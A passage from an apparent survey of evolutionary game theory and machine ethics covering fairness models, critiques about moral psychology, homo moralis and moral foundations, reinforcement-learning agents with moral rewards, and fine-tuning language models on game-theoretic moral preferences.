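An outside institution could also reward fair behaviour, and Han's group has looked for ways to do this at the lowest cost. Han describes schemes that reward agents only when the number of cooperative or fair agents meets a set condition. For a wide range of conditions, these schemes did better than giving rewards regardless of the population's behaviour.

On networks, the institution can also choose recipients based on their neighbours. This is harder on scale-free networks, where rewards for good behaviour can end up helping agents that exploit cooperators. Most of the detailed results concern cooperation, but in 2021 Theodor Cimpeanu, Cedric Perret and Han applied the approach to the ultimatum game. They found that an institution needed less information about the population when some agents had more connections than others.

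Which behaviour the institution rewards also matters. In the three-strategy example above, a reward for high offers goes to fair and easygoing agents alike, so easygoing agents can still spread by chance. To keep low agents out of an easygoing population, the reward would have to exceed 0.3, the extra payoff from making low offers. A reward for being unwilling to accept low offers could be much smaller, since even a small one gives fair agents an advantage over easygoing ones. But when nobody makes low offers, the institution can't observe who would reject them.

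### Choosing fair partners

In *Machine Ethics*, Pereira describes another explanation of fairness, from the cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard. As people came to depend more on cooperation, they had to attract partners, and those who shared the gains in a balanced way were more attractive as partners. According to this account, which Pereira calls mutualist, morality developed because finding partners became more important, not because people found new ways to punish free-riders.

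Pereira thinks this could fill a gap in contractualism, a family of moral theories that explain moral rules as terms people could agree on. Contractualists describe this way of thinking in detail but haven't explained why people think this way when nobody signed a contract. In the mutualist account, people who respect each other's interests are often better off, even if they aren't trying to benefit themselves.

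Pereira presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't model it, but a short calculation shows how partner choice could lead to nearly equal shares. Suppose a responder can reject an offer and find a new partner, which reduces its payoff by s, and is then equally likely to be the proposer or the responder. If the new pair reaches an agreement, the responder can expect 1/2 − s from leaving, so it should reject anything less. With s = 0.05, proposers would have to offer 45 per cent.

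If the same player is always the responder, however, proposers can offer very little. A responder that leaves can expect only the same offer from another proposer, minus s, so it has no reason to leave. Partner choice therefore supports equal shares in this example only because the players have equally good alternatives.

### Equal shares without a concern for fairness

The cake-division models explain how a population could come to demand equal shares, but their agents never choose to reject an unfair division. An agent that demands half gets nothing from a greedy partner because the rules give both players nothing when their demands add up to more than the whole cake. In the ultimatum models, agents become willing to reject low offers because rejection protects their reputation or reduces a rival's payoff.

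A minimum demand is not the same as a concern for fairness. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* cites experiments outside the usual student populations in which people also rejected offers of more than half. An agent with only a minimum demand would accept any such offer, however unequal. Philosophers have questioned whether a habit of demanding half amounts to a sense of justice.

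*Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023) comes closer to modelling a concern for fairness by giving some agents a dislike of unequal shares. Two players bid for shares of a sum of uncertain size, and neither gets anything if their bids add up to more than the sum. Agents that dislike inequality bid less, so they reach agreement more often and have higher average payoffs than purely self-interested agents. But this advantage isn't robust to even slight uncertainty about the opponent's type.

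Equal division also depends on the players being in the same position. Alexander and Skyrms chose a case in which neither player has a greater need or a better claim, so it is easy to call equal shares fair. If one player had baked the cake, many people would think it fair for that player to get more.

Even a difference that has nothing to do with need or merit can make inequality stable. If red players demand two thirds from blue players, and blue players demand one third from red ones, nobody gains by changing their demand and no cake goes to waste. Equal division is more efficient than the mixture of greedy and modest players, but it is no more efficient than this arrangement.

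Differences in strength raise a similar problem, because a strong player may take the whole cake without bargaining. Pereira describes a theory by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that prehistoric groups punished bullies and so created more equal societies. Boehm says that mathematical models of altruism have neglected bullies, whom he regards as more serious free-riders than cheats. If he is right, people had to restrain the strongest members of their group before they could bargain on the equal terms that cake-division models assume.

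## What population models leave out about moral psychology

An agent that demands half the cake may have no idea that demanding more would be unfair. Philosophers began raising this point against Skyrms's evolutionary account of justice soon after he published it in 1996. Veit (2019), in *Modeling Morality*, quotes a 1999 commentary by Philip Kitcher, who grants that it is important to show how fair behaviour could arise and last under natural selection, but adds that doing so doesn't necessarily explain the "superstructure of concepts and principles" with which people appraise behaviour.

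*A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) describes a related complaint that D'Arms made in 2000, which asked whether such models are about altruism or morality. Altruism is a pattern of behaviour in which an agent helps others and ends up worse off itself. Bees are altruistic in this sense, but presumably not moral. Morality also requires the agent to have something more, such as a capacity for guilt.

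D'Arms also argued that guilt would be pointless if the models were complete. If agents that demand more than half the cake respond to the resulting loss, they will go back to demanding half without feeling guilty, because, as D'Arms put it, "recognition of the lost returns should suffice". But guilt does seem to help sustain people's norms, so an explanation in which guilt has no role is probably incomplete.

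Comparing agents that act alike but differ inside shows more precisely what the models omit.

### Motive and emotion

Suppose two people each give £100 to a food bank, one because she wants people to eat and the other because he wants his neighbours to admire him. A reputation model leaves out their motives and gives both a good label for helping. Alexander, in a 2007 book that Veit discusses at length, would say that the second donor conforms to morality only "thinly", because conforming "thickly" also requires enough of the beliefs, intentions and desires that we associate with moral action.

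A modeller could add a strategy of helping only when watched, which would separate donors who do this from donors who also give in secret. But a donor who gives in secret because it makes him feel superior would still have the same strategy as one who gives in secret for another reason. Each added strategy captures one more difference in behaviour, but agents who share a strategy can still have different motives.

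Volkov illustrates the role of emotion with a dictatorship that uses threats to force citizens to inform on their neighbours. Suppose one informer feels intense guilt and wants to stop, while another doesn't care. A model that records only actions would treat them as the same, though the guilty informer will probably stop sooner if the threat weakens. Volkov distinguishes how guilt feels from the push it gives towards certain actions. The guilty informer has both the feeling and the push to stop, but the threat is stronger than the push.

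O'Connor notes that sociopaths reason and learn perfectly well but don't behave morally in the normal way, because of emotional deficits. This suggests that calculation is a poor substitute for moral emotion in people, even if a simulated agent can manage without it.

Han and Pereira acknowledge part of this omission. They describe both their evolutionary models and Pereira's earlier logic programs as treating morality "sans emotions". They also say the strategies in the evolutionary models stand for "emotions" (their quotation marks), by which they mean conscious or unconscious heuristics. The two descriptions are compatible only if a model can represent what an emotion does without representing how it feels, which is the functionalist premise of their work.

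### Judging others and giving reasons

Alice and Carol both refuse to help Bob, who recently refused to help somebody else. Alice refuses because she looked up Bob's label and it is bad. Carol refuses because she thinks Bob acted wrongly and deserves it. If they learn that Bob was ill when he refused, Carol has a reason to change her mind, but Alice has one only if the norm includes a rule about illness.

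O'Connor lists two abilities that Carol has and Alice may lack. One is theory of mind, the ability to understand that others have minds like one's own, which Carol needs to judge Bob's intentions. The other is moral judgement as the philosopher Richard Joyce understands it, which includes thoughts such as "Brian deserves punishment for breaking rule X" and requires language. But O'Connor also cites research suggesting that people in some cultures ignore intentions when they make moral judgements, so a model without intentions may be more accurate for some societies than for others.

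An agent may also be able to state its reasons, and agents that act alike for different reasons may respond differently to new information. Suppose two workers each reject 30 per cent of a joint payment. One has a fixed minimum demand of 40 per cent, and the other objects that he did half of the work. If records then show that each did only a quarter of the work, the second worker should accept the offer, but the first will still refuse it.

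According to White's (2020) *Pereira book review*, Pereira and António Lopes hold in *Machine Ethics* that a moral machine must give reasons for its behaviour and respond to the reasons of others. The agents in the evolutionary models don't meet this requirement. Pereira's logic programs come closer, since they use argumentation and counterfactuals to decide what is permissible, but they model a single agent without a culture.

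### Learning a norm and being bound by it

Two adults keep an agreement they could profit from breaking. One learned to keep agreements as a child, from parents who explained why it mattered and from friends who were hurt when she didn't. The other copied the habit last week from a neighbour who was doing well. Under the imitation rule with β = 1, an agent that meets a cheat earning 2 more than itself copies the cheat with probability 0.88. That seems about right for the second adult, but the first would still have her reasons and feelings after meeting a richer neighbour.

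The basic models have no equivalent of childhood. Yet O'Connor reports that children show empathy early, that they soon distinguish moral norms from conventions, and that moral education affects how common and how strong guilt is. Han and Pereira present their work as a supplement to accounts of individual development, since it deals with how morality evolves over generations.

They also suggest letting agents take part in their own development. An agent could work out how it would have fared if it had felt guilty earlier and acted accordingly, then adjust its level of guilt. This would improve on copying a complete strategy. But the agent would raise its guilt only if doing so would have improved its payoff, so it would learn when guilt is useful to it rather than when it has done wrong.

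A norm can also have more authority for one agent than for another. O'Connor describes a study in which Amish schoolchildren agreed that working on Sunday would be all right if God said so, but most disagreed when asked the same question about stealing. Of two children who never steal, one might regard the ban as a rule that the right authority could lift, while the other might think stealing would be wrong whatever anyone said. A model that records only whether they steal can't distinguish them.

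Psychologists and philosophers say that people *internalise* a norm when they come to believe that they should follow it whether or not they expect a sanction. *Moral projection* is the sense that a norm holds objectively, not just in one's own culture. Evolution may be able to explain both traits. O'Connor mentions Kyle Stanford's proposal that moral projection benefits individuals by helping them coordinate, because those who judge an action to be right also have an incentive to do it.

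Alexander goes further and argues that moral norms are "real and binding" because, given how a society is structured, following them serves everyone's long-term interest. Veit rejects this step. A rule that serves people's interests gives them a practical reason to follow it only if they have the relevant aims and live in the right kind of society. Moral authority, as people usually understand it, doesn't depend on their aims or their society.

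The previous section's example of red and blue players dividing a cake supports Veit's objection. Blue players do best by demanding only a third, but it would be odd to conclude that they have a moral duty to do so.

### Can richer models meet the objection?

Alexander doesn't think evolutionary game theory alone can explain morality. Veit reports that Alexander suggests adding "non-strategic, psychological elements" to the models and combining the models with experimental psychology and the theory of bounded rationality, which studies how agents decide with limited information and computing power.

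Yet Alexander also doubts that enriching the models can ever be enough. We can call a strategy "punish", but the model will still describe agents that behave *as if* they were punishing, and we wanted to know "why people really punish". Volkov illustrates the worry with an imagined world that the usual models fit as well as they fit ours. People there recite rules every morning, including one about punishing unfair sharers, and follow them only because they benefit from doing so.

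Volkov replies that the objection is hard to answer only because critics haven't specified what "really" punishing involves. He therefore adopts a definition of morality from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are. According to *emotionism*, moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Psychologists often describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines people to do. For instance, unfair treatment triggers anger, which inclines people to correct the offender. On this account, people really punish when such a mechanism influences their decision, and a modeller can represent the mechanism.

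In his demonstration, 200 agents on a network play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Some agents are unemotional and copy whatever earns more. The others are emotional and can become angry. An emotional agent loses d when a partner defects against it. It may then punish the partner, which lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and the partner's by 2, and gives it a satisfaction of v. It starts defecting only if it would gain more than d. From time to time, agents compare the average payoffs of emotional and unemotional neighbours and may change type.

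With d = 1 and v = 2, an emotional cooperator that punishes a defector gets 1 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The defector gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Emotional and unemotional cooperators coexisted at these values. With d = 0.1 and v = 1.5, emotional defectors survived alongside emotional cooperators. In the emotionist sense, whether an agent is moral depends on what influences its choice, not on what it chooses. Volkov therefore counts the second population as completely moral in this sense, despite its defectors, but not the first, where all agents cooperate and some feel nothing.

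The demonstration has a problem with how it counts payoffs. The emotional cooperator's payoff of 1.5 includes the satisfaction of punishing and the distress of being wronged, and without them it is 0.5. If agents compare the full 1.5 when they change type, as Volkov's description suggests, anger spreads partly because it is satisfying. That assumes an answer to the puzzle of why people have an emotion that makes them give something up. If agents compared only the 0.5, an unemotional agent that made all the same choices would do as well as an angry one, so anger could spread only through its effect on behaviour. Models of evolving preferences avoid this confusion by separating what an agent wants from what makes its type spread.

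Volkov calls his own model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger and sets aside how robust its results are. He needs only one counterexample to the claim that no interesting conception of morality can be modelled, and the model serves that purpose fairly well. It includes an influence that an agent can have without acting on it, which the ordinary strategies lack.

Volkov also argues that a purely behavioural reading becomes implausible as agents grow more complicated. This is less convincing, because chess programs are complicated too and nobody infers that they are angry. His better argument is that the anger mechanism corresponds to something in people but to nothing in the rule-reciters, though the evidence for that correspondence has to come from psychology.

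Emotionism also has limits as a definition. Volkov admits that we can remember a wrong from twenty years ago without emotion, and that tripping in front of someone we are attracted to may cause intense shame without being a moral matter. He is most confident about modelling the simpler versions of emotionism. In Allan Gibbard's more complex version, a moral judgement expresses acceptance of a norm about which emotions are appropriate. That version is closer to Carol's judgement of Bob, but it would be much harder to model.

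### What abstraction is good for

A defender of the simpler models can answer D'Arms by pointing out how much of the agents' calculation is done for them by the mathematics. Real people can't work out the long-run payoff of every action. Alexander argues that moral sentiments motivate them instead, and that they use moral theories to decide what to do. Veit gives the example of a person kept awake by a neighbour's dog who never even considers poisoning it. Guilt and moral rules are not redundant, because they help people act well without the calculation. This is a good answer, but it comes from the theory of bounded rationality, not from the evolutionary models.

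Leaving out psychology also makes it easier to see why a behaviour spreads. The condition rb > c from the section on affiliation applies whether helpers act from sympathy, habit or fear of God. A model that included these motives, along with upbringing and temperament, might produce just as much cooperation, but it would be hard to tell that assortment was responsible.

O'Connor defends the focus on behaviour by arguing that an organism's psychology affects its reproductive success only through what the organism does, so a model can leave open which disposition produces the behaviour. To fill that gap, O'Connor recommends starting with a trait people are known to have, finding out from experiments what behaviour it causes, modelling how that behaviour could evolve, and then returning to the evidence to improve the model.

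Evolutionary game models can help explain a trait that psychologists have already found, but O'Connor acknowledges that it is quite difficult to predict which traits will evolve in given conditions. It can also be hard to tell which of two known traits explains a behavior. Economists have argued over whether people share equally because of a dislike of inequality that is probably at least partly innate, or because they follow a social norm that evolved culturally. A model in which equal sharing spreads is compatible with both explanations.

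Veit thinks that critics ask for too much when they demand a complete explanation, which he calls a "faulty ideal". He borrows the economist Robert Sugden's view of models as artificial worlds that could be real. We can draw conclusions from them about our own world if the two are similar in relevant ways. Alexander studied cooperation, trust, fairness and retribution, using five kinds of population model for each. Veit argues that we learn little from any one of these twenty models, but that together they support the claim that population structure matters to the evolution of morality.

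The philosopher Arnon Levy is more sceptical. According to Veit, Levy thinks modellers such as Skyrms and Alexander mostly learn about their own models, because they don't add causal details to match the evidence. Veit replies that Alexander does make his models more realistic step by step, for instance by letting agents choose their partners. That reply is fair when it comes to social structure. But in all twenty models, strategies spread through success, so the models' agreement isn't evidence about human psychology.

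Evidence can change how we interpret a model without changing its mathematics. Veit reports that Alexander Rosenberg and Stefan Linquist examined the popular idea that human cooperation began with big-game hunting, the story behind the stag hunt. The evidence suggested that hunting big game was a worse strategy than gathering, so early humans probably didn't face the stag hunt's payoffs when they hunted. Rosenberg and Linquist proposed shared childcare instead, which fits the same game. This matters for moral psychology because we would expect different feelings to support childcare than to support hunting.

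White's review of *Machine Ethics* is closer to these defences than to the criticisms. White, who has also modelled the individual moral agent, is sympathetic to Pereira's work and hopes that it can help societies foresee the effects of new institutions. He asks whether "psychologically realistic" models at different levels of organisation, including the large scale at which Pereira's group works, could help with this. He is asking for psychological detail in addition to population models.

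### Explaining, predicting and designing

How much an omission matters depends on what the model is for.

| Left out | Explaining origins | Predicting behaviour | Designing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Can stay open if several motives would have produced the behaviour | Needed when observers or rewards change | Needed if the agent will act unobserved |
| Emotion | Needed to explain guilt, but not to explain apology | Needed for people, who don't act on calculation alone | Optional if another mechanism does the same work |
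| Judgement of others | Labels may be enough for reputation, but not for blame | Needed where people accept excuses | Needed if the agent will hold people responsible |
| Stated reasons | Matter only once there is language | Needed when people can argue about a case | Needed if people must be able to challenge a decision |
| Moral development | Needed to separate learned from inherited traits | Needed to compare people with different upbringings | Needed if the agent goes on learning in use |
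| Authority of the norm | Needed to explain obedience without sanctions | Needed when sanctions disappear | Needed if the agent could escape sanctions |

Leaving out moral psychology does least harm when a researcher wants to know how a behaviour could have originated. It may not harm predictions until conditions change. Suppose half of all donors give out of sympathy and half give to impress others. As long as somebody is always watching, a model without motives correctly predicts that everyone gives. If half of all opportunities to give become anonymous, giving falls to 75 per cent, and the model cannot predict the fall.

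A developer can choose what goes into an artificial agent. A delivery robot can compensate people for damage without feeling anything, so its lack of emotion may not be a defect. Evolutionary models can help the developer predict whether software that pays compensation will remain in use when operators can replace it with a version that never pays. But these models can't determine whether the robot owes compensation in a disputed case, or how it should explain its decision to the person whose property it damaged.

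### Strategies, parameters and labels

Even for explaining origins, the models have technical weaknesses that affect what they can show about psychology. One is that they can include only the inner differences that the researcher's list of strategies distinguishes. The guilt models, for example, would classify a person who never cheats because she knows how guilty she would feel as an unconditional cooperator, the same as someone who cooperates without any capacity for guilt.

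The results also depend on parameters that researchers mostly set by assumption. In the donation game described at the start, lowering β was enough to produce a good deal of cooperation. Before attributing a population's cooperation to guilt or a sense of fairness, a researcher would have to rule out that its members were just paying little attention to payoffs. Testing a model at many settings shows how much its result depends on them, but researchers need measurements to find out which setting describes real people.

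Labels can also suggest conclusions that the mathematics doesn't support. The guilt models would give the same results if the payoff lost to guilt were a fine. Han and Pereira write of equipping robots with "the capacity for feeling guilt", but nothing in the models shows whether a robot feels anything. At the end of the same chapter, they more cautiously compare their simulations to fiction, which can give theorists of emotion and morality interesting conjectures but not direct evidence.

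## Agents with evolved or learned moral preferences

Economists who study the evolution of preferences use an *indirect evolutionary approach*, which separates the two roles that payoff seems to play in Volkov's model of anger. Each agent chooses the action with the highest utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Its payoff then determines whether its preferences spread. An agent may get utility from its partner doing well, but this preference will last only if agents that have it earn enough payoff themselves.

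In this approach, agents have moral preferences instead of fixed strategies. A strategy for the donation game does not specify what to do in the stag hunt, but an agent that values its partner's payoff can work out what to do in either game. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, cites a public goods experiment in which only 30 to 40 per cent of people had purely self-regarding preferences.

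### What if everyone did the same?

In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied agents that partly judge an action by what would happen if everyone took it. They called such an agent *homo moralis* and gave it the utility

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner acted likewise

where κ is the agent's degree of morality, between 0 and 1. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish. An agent with κ = 1 ignores what its partner is actually going to do, and economists call it Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. Istrate notes that the connection to Kant's own ideas is quite loose.

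In the donation game, suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. The agent's utilities are

cooperate: (1 − κ)(qb − c) + κ(b − c)

defect: (1 − κ)qb

The difference is κb − c, so the agent cooperates when

κ > c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, the agent helps whenever κ is above 0.2. This condition does not depend on the partner's behaviour, q, so the agent would help even a known defector.

The condition is rb > c from the section on affiliation, with κ in place of the assortment r. A proof by Alger and Weibull explains the match. Under their assumptions, *homo moralis* with κ equal to r is evolutionarily stable, and newcomers can invade any population whose preferences lead to different behaviour.

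In the donation game, every κ above c/b produces the same action, so the game can't show why κ should equal r exactly. A game in which agents choose how much to give can. Giving an amount x lowers the giver's payoff by x²/2 and raises the partner's by 4x, so *Homo moralis* gives 4κ. If r = 0.25, a population with κ = 0.25 gives 1 each and everyone earns 3.5. A rare selfish newcomer gives nothing, but a quarter of its partners are selfish too, so it earns 3. A newcomer with κ = 0.5 gives 2 and also earns 3, because the extra giving lowers its payoff by more than it gains from the extra given by partners of its own type. Evolution therefore favours a moderate morality here, although everyone would earn 8 if all gave 4.

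The theorem assumes a large population whose members meet in pairs. Agents can't see each other's preferences, but they know the mix of preferences they face and choose the action that best satisfies their own. The theorem also assumes that any preference can appear by mutation, that *homo moralis* has a single best choice, and that r stays fixed. When agents meet at random, r is 0 and the result is selfishness.

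Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, cite two challenges to the result and its assumptions. Jonathan Newton found that the result isn't robust if assortment itself evolves, as it does when agents choose their partners. Aslihan Akdeniz, Christopher Graser and Matthijs van Veelen found that when agents can randomise, altruists do at least as well as Kantians. Altruists give weight to their partner's actual payoff, while Kantians consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

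The two motives can lead to different choices in the stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent whose partner is certain to hunt hare gets 2 by hunting hare and 0 by hunting stag. If everyone made the same choice, each agent would get 4 from stag and 2 from hare, so *homo moralis* hunts stag even without its partner when 4κ > 2, or κ > 1/2. An altruist that values its partner's payoff as much as its own would hunt hare, because switching to stag would lower its own payoff by 2 and raise its partner's by only 1.

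The philosopher Jon Elster calls this kind of reasoning magical thinking, since the agent acts as if its choice could change its partner's. That description is fair, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner to hunt stag. But an agent that tends to meet its own kind does well by choosing as if it did. When a few stag hunters appear in a population of hare hunters, they earn 4r on average, against 2 for the rest, so they do better when r is above 1/2. Istrate takes no position on whether people ought to reason this way, and cites experiments in which they often do.

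A Kantian agent can still do badly when several actions would be equally good if everyone took them. In one of Istrate's examples, two players get 5 each if both choose C or both choose E, but only 1 and 2 if one chooses C and the other E, which is worse for both than any other outcome. Sometimes the best rule for everyone is to randomise. Suppose 20 people may enter a draw, and an entrant wins only if nobody else enters. Nobody wins if all enter or all stay out, so a Kantian enters with probability 1/20, and someone wins about 38 per cent of the time. Istrate proves that finding the best common rule of this kind can be computationally intractable, even in two-player games.

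### Five moral foundations

Alger and Weibull's agents differ only in how moral they are, but psychologists describe morality as more varied. According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed from questionnaires, people judge actions by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Avataneo and colleagues asked which of these concerns evolution could sustain.

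In this model, an agent adds a moral reward to its payoffs before it chooses an action. Each foundation determines which action earns the reward, given what the partner does. The last two columns show these rules applied to the donation game.

| Foundation | The rewarded action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Leaves the partner best off | Cooperate | Cooperate |
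| Fairness | Makes payoffs most equal | Cooperate | Defect |
| Loyalty | Helps a partner who acts for the common good, harms one who doesn't | Cooperate | Defect |
| Authority | Gives the agent the greatest advantage over its partner | Defect | Defect |
| Sanctity | Would be best if both took it | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Care and Sanctity reward the same actions here, but not in every game. Suppose two friends want to meet, and both prefer the park to the café. If one has gone to the café, the other joins her there if motivated by Care, but goes to the park anyway if motivated by Sanctity. Avataneo and colleagues prove that any two of the five foundations lead to different behaviour in some game. They identify *homo moralis* with Sanctity.

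Moral agents survive in this model because each agent sees its partner's preferences and can respond to them. Meetings are random, so assortment can't protect moral agents. In the donation game, the reward for helping a cooperator must equal c exactly. It has to be at least c for two moral agents to be willing to help each other, and no more than c for them to be willing to refuse a newcomer that cooperates any less reliably than they do.

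A larger reward fails because it leads fair-minded agents to help newcomers that sometimes defect. If c = 1 and the reward for helping a cooperator is 1.2, they would help a newcomer that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, because the expected reward of 1.08 exceeds c. The newcomer gets as much help as anyone else and gives less, so it spreads. For the same reason, the reward for helping a defector under Care and Sanctity must stay below c. Avataneo and colleagues conclude that a society in which meekness overrides everything else will be taken over by newcomers who behave amorally.

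All the foundations except Authority can be stable in a prisoner's dilemma. All five can be stable in games like the stag hunt, where it is best to do what one's partner does. In hawk–dove games, where it is best to do the opposite, only Fairness and Loyalty are stable. These two are stable in practically every two-player, two-action game that has any stable preference.

The five foundations are also partly redundant. Leaving aside special cases, every stable preference rewards either unconditional cooperation or cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. Fairness and Sanctity together can produce both patterns, and so can Care and Loyalty. Authority is needed only for special cases. Either Fairness or Loyalty, taught to children as a single principle, would survive and bring every available improvement in payoffs.

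These results depend on how the foundations are defined in the model, which has no groups or ranks. Loyalty means kindness towards those who behave well, not attachment to a group or an old partner, and Authority means a preference for being ahead, with no deference to superiors. The finding that Authority is nearly superfluous may therefore have little bearing on respect for parents or judges. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge these gaps in the model.

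The assumption that agents see each other's preferences matters as much. Avataneo and colleagues support it with an experiment in which strangers who had talked for as little as ten minutes were better at predicting whether the other would cooperate. But people still misjudge one another, and when the researchers let observation occasionally fail, hawk–dove games no longer had any stable preference. The prisoner's dilemma also lost its stable preferences if observation failed independently for each agent. Earlier work found that when preferences are completely hidden and agents meet at random, evolution favours those that maximise their own payoff. Moral preferences therefore need some form of protection to evolve, and the two models provide it in different ways.

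Avataneo and colleagues also compared countries using the World Values Survey. Their theory predicts more Sanctity and less Care in market economies, and the data fit. However, they measured Sanctity by how far people ranked goals such as free speech and democracy above low prices and law and order, which is very different from purity or selflessness. Many other differences between rich and poor countries could also produce the same correlation.

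### Agents that learn from moral rewards

Evolution changes the preferences in a population over generations, while reinforcement learning changes the behaviour of an individual agent. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each, and comes to choose those that have led to higher rewards. A researcher can give the agent a moral motive by replacing its game payoff with a different reward, known as an intrinsic reward.

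In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used rewards they had first tried on pairs of agents in 2023. The pairs played repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma, in which someone must accept a loss to spare everyone a larger one. The researchers studied when selfish learners and four kinds of moral learner cooperated, defected or exploited each other.

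The table shows which action earns the most reward in a single round. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in the 2024 study, and the stag hunt payoffs are the ones used earlier.

| Agent | Reward | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt with a hare hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | Defect | Hare |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | Hare |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time | Cooperate with recent cooperators, otherwise no preference | No preference |
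| Equality | 1 for equal payoffs, less for unequal ones | Do what the partner does | Hare |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | Cooperate | Stag |

The utilitarian and equality agents are rewarded for consequences, so their behaviour changes with the game. A utilitarian agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, but it won't hunt stag if its partner hunts hare, because the pair would earn 3 in total instead of the 4 they would earn by both hunting hare. The kindness agent hunts stag whatever its partner does, since its reward depends only on whether the action is labelled as cooperation. Motives based on consequences can therefore be applied to a new game once the agent knows the payoffs, while those based on a norm need someone to specify which action counts as cooperation.

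Under these rewards, a selfish agent can also exploit a utilitarian one. If the selfish agent learns to defect, it gets 4 in each round and the utilitarian agent gets 0. The utilitarian agent still prefers to cooperate, because their total would fall from 4 to 2 if it defected too.

### Mixed populations and self-sabotage

The 2024 study put 16 learners into each population and let them choose partners for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw everybody's latest move, picked a partner and played one round, and this was repeated 30,000 times. The study also added four antisocial types, such as one that tries to minimise the pair's total payoff and one that gets a reward for every defection. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

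About 70 per cent of agents cooperated by the end when utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority. With a deontological majority, only 60 per cent did, even though the deontological agents themselves almost always cooperated. They tended to choose antisocial partners, who then exploited them.

Their reward explains this odd preference. A deontological agent lost 5 if it defected against a partner that had cooperated last time, and nothing else affected its reward. All the learners chose a random move 5 per cent of the time, so even a well-trained agent defected by accident in about 2.5 per cent of rounds. With a recent cooperator, that meant an average loss of 0.125 per round. With a recent defector, the agent lost nothing because defecting broke no rule. People can also keep a rule by avoiding situations where they might break it, as when someone who has promised never to refuse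 a beggar crosses the street whenever she sees one.

Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour self-sabotaging and warn that narrow norms may harm a whole population. The agent acted to avoid breaking the norm, not to promote what the norm is supposed to protect. A modeller using a list of fixed strategies would probably have missed the problem, because they would have had to think of "seek out defectors to stay blameless" in advance.

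Selfish agents mostly learned to defect. They cooperated most, about 40 per cent of the time, in the population dominated by equality agents, which cooperated about as often. An equality agent gets the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, so it can't be relied on to cooperate either.

Prosocial agents generally earned lower game payoffs than selfish and antisocial ones, and deontological agents earned the least. However, they often scored well on their own moral reward, so learning did not lead them to change. Learning explains how an agent comes to act on a motive, but not how the motive could survive if agents also copied one another's motives according to game payoffs. Under such copying, the deontological motive would probably have been among the first to disappear.

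Some machine-learning researchers combine the two processes. Each agent learns during its lifetime under a fixed intrinsic reward, and selection changes that reward between generations. This is the indirect evolutionary approach with learners in place of perfectly rational players, and it has the same problem of protecting prosocial motives from exploitation.

### Moral rewards for language models

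A language model already has habits of behaviour before it plays any game, but developers can change them by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a chosen task. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, with utilitarian and deontological rewards for its moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They report that a model previously trained to play selfishly could unlearn that behaviour, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games of the same kind.

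*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised. It also notes that the method rewards the model's final choice and ignores its reasoning. A better test would be a game in which a model with a moral motive would act differently from one with a habit of cooperating. For example, if its partner is certain to hunt hare, a model that had acquired the utilitarian motive should also hunt hare, while one that had only learned to pick the cooperative option would hunt stag.

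Fine-tuning can also start from an economist's utility function. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computed what a selfish agent and *homo moralis* would each do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on those choices. The model learned from examples of the right answer rather than from rewards for its own attempts. Those examples can be no better than the utility function and the beliefs about partners that the researchers chose for the agents.

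*Pedagogical Games* provides evidence that training in games can affect behaviour elsewhere. It fine-tuned models on games presented as numbers, without moral language, and then observed them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, which is harder to explain as a memorised response to a familiar payoff table. The reduction occurred only when the models had trained on repeated public goods games and the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games didn't have this effect. One possible reason is that a pair can sustain cooperation by retaliating against each other, whereas a contribution to a public good also benefits people who contributed nothing.

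In all of this work on learning, the researchers choose the moral reward or utility themselves, deciding, for example, that equality matters or that defecting against a cooperator deserves a penalty of 5. Alger and Weibull specified less. They fixed how agents meet and what they know, allowed any preference to compete, and found that *homo moralis* was the one that lasted. But a developer can't wait for a population of deployed agents to evolve good motives, and the motives that spread might not be good.

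*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists simplicity, inflexibility and an inability to adapt as weaknesses of hand-written rewards. However, anyone can read such a reward and see what behaviour it rewards, which is much harder when a model learns its values from people's preferences between answers. The roadmap proposes combining the two approaches. The learned part could correct a crude rule such as the deontological penalty, but it could also reproduce people's mistakes, as Pereira, Han and Lopes warned.

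## Cognitive models of the individual moral agent

The learning agents described above have moral motives, but they don't work out why an action is wrong or consider what another agent wants. Some researchers model this reasoning directly. Most of them study one agent at a time, so we don't yet know whether their agents would survive among competitors.

### Judging a trolley case with a logic program

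Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs take a description of a case, written as if–then rules, and produce a verdict on each available action. In the trolley case, an agent can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track where one man is standing. The rules give the consequences of diverting the trolley, including that it hits the man.

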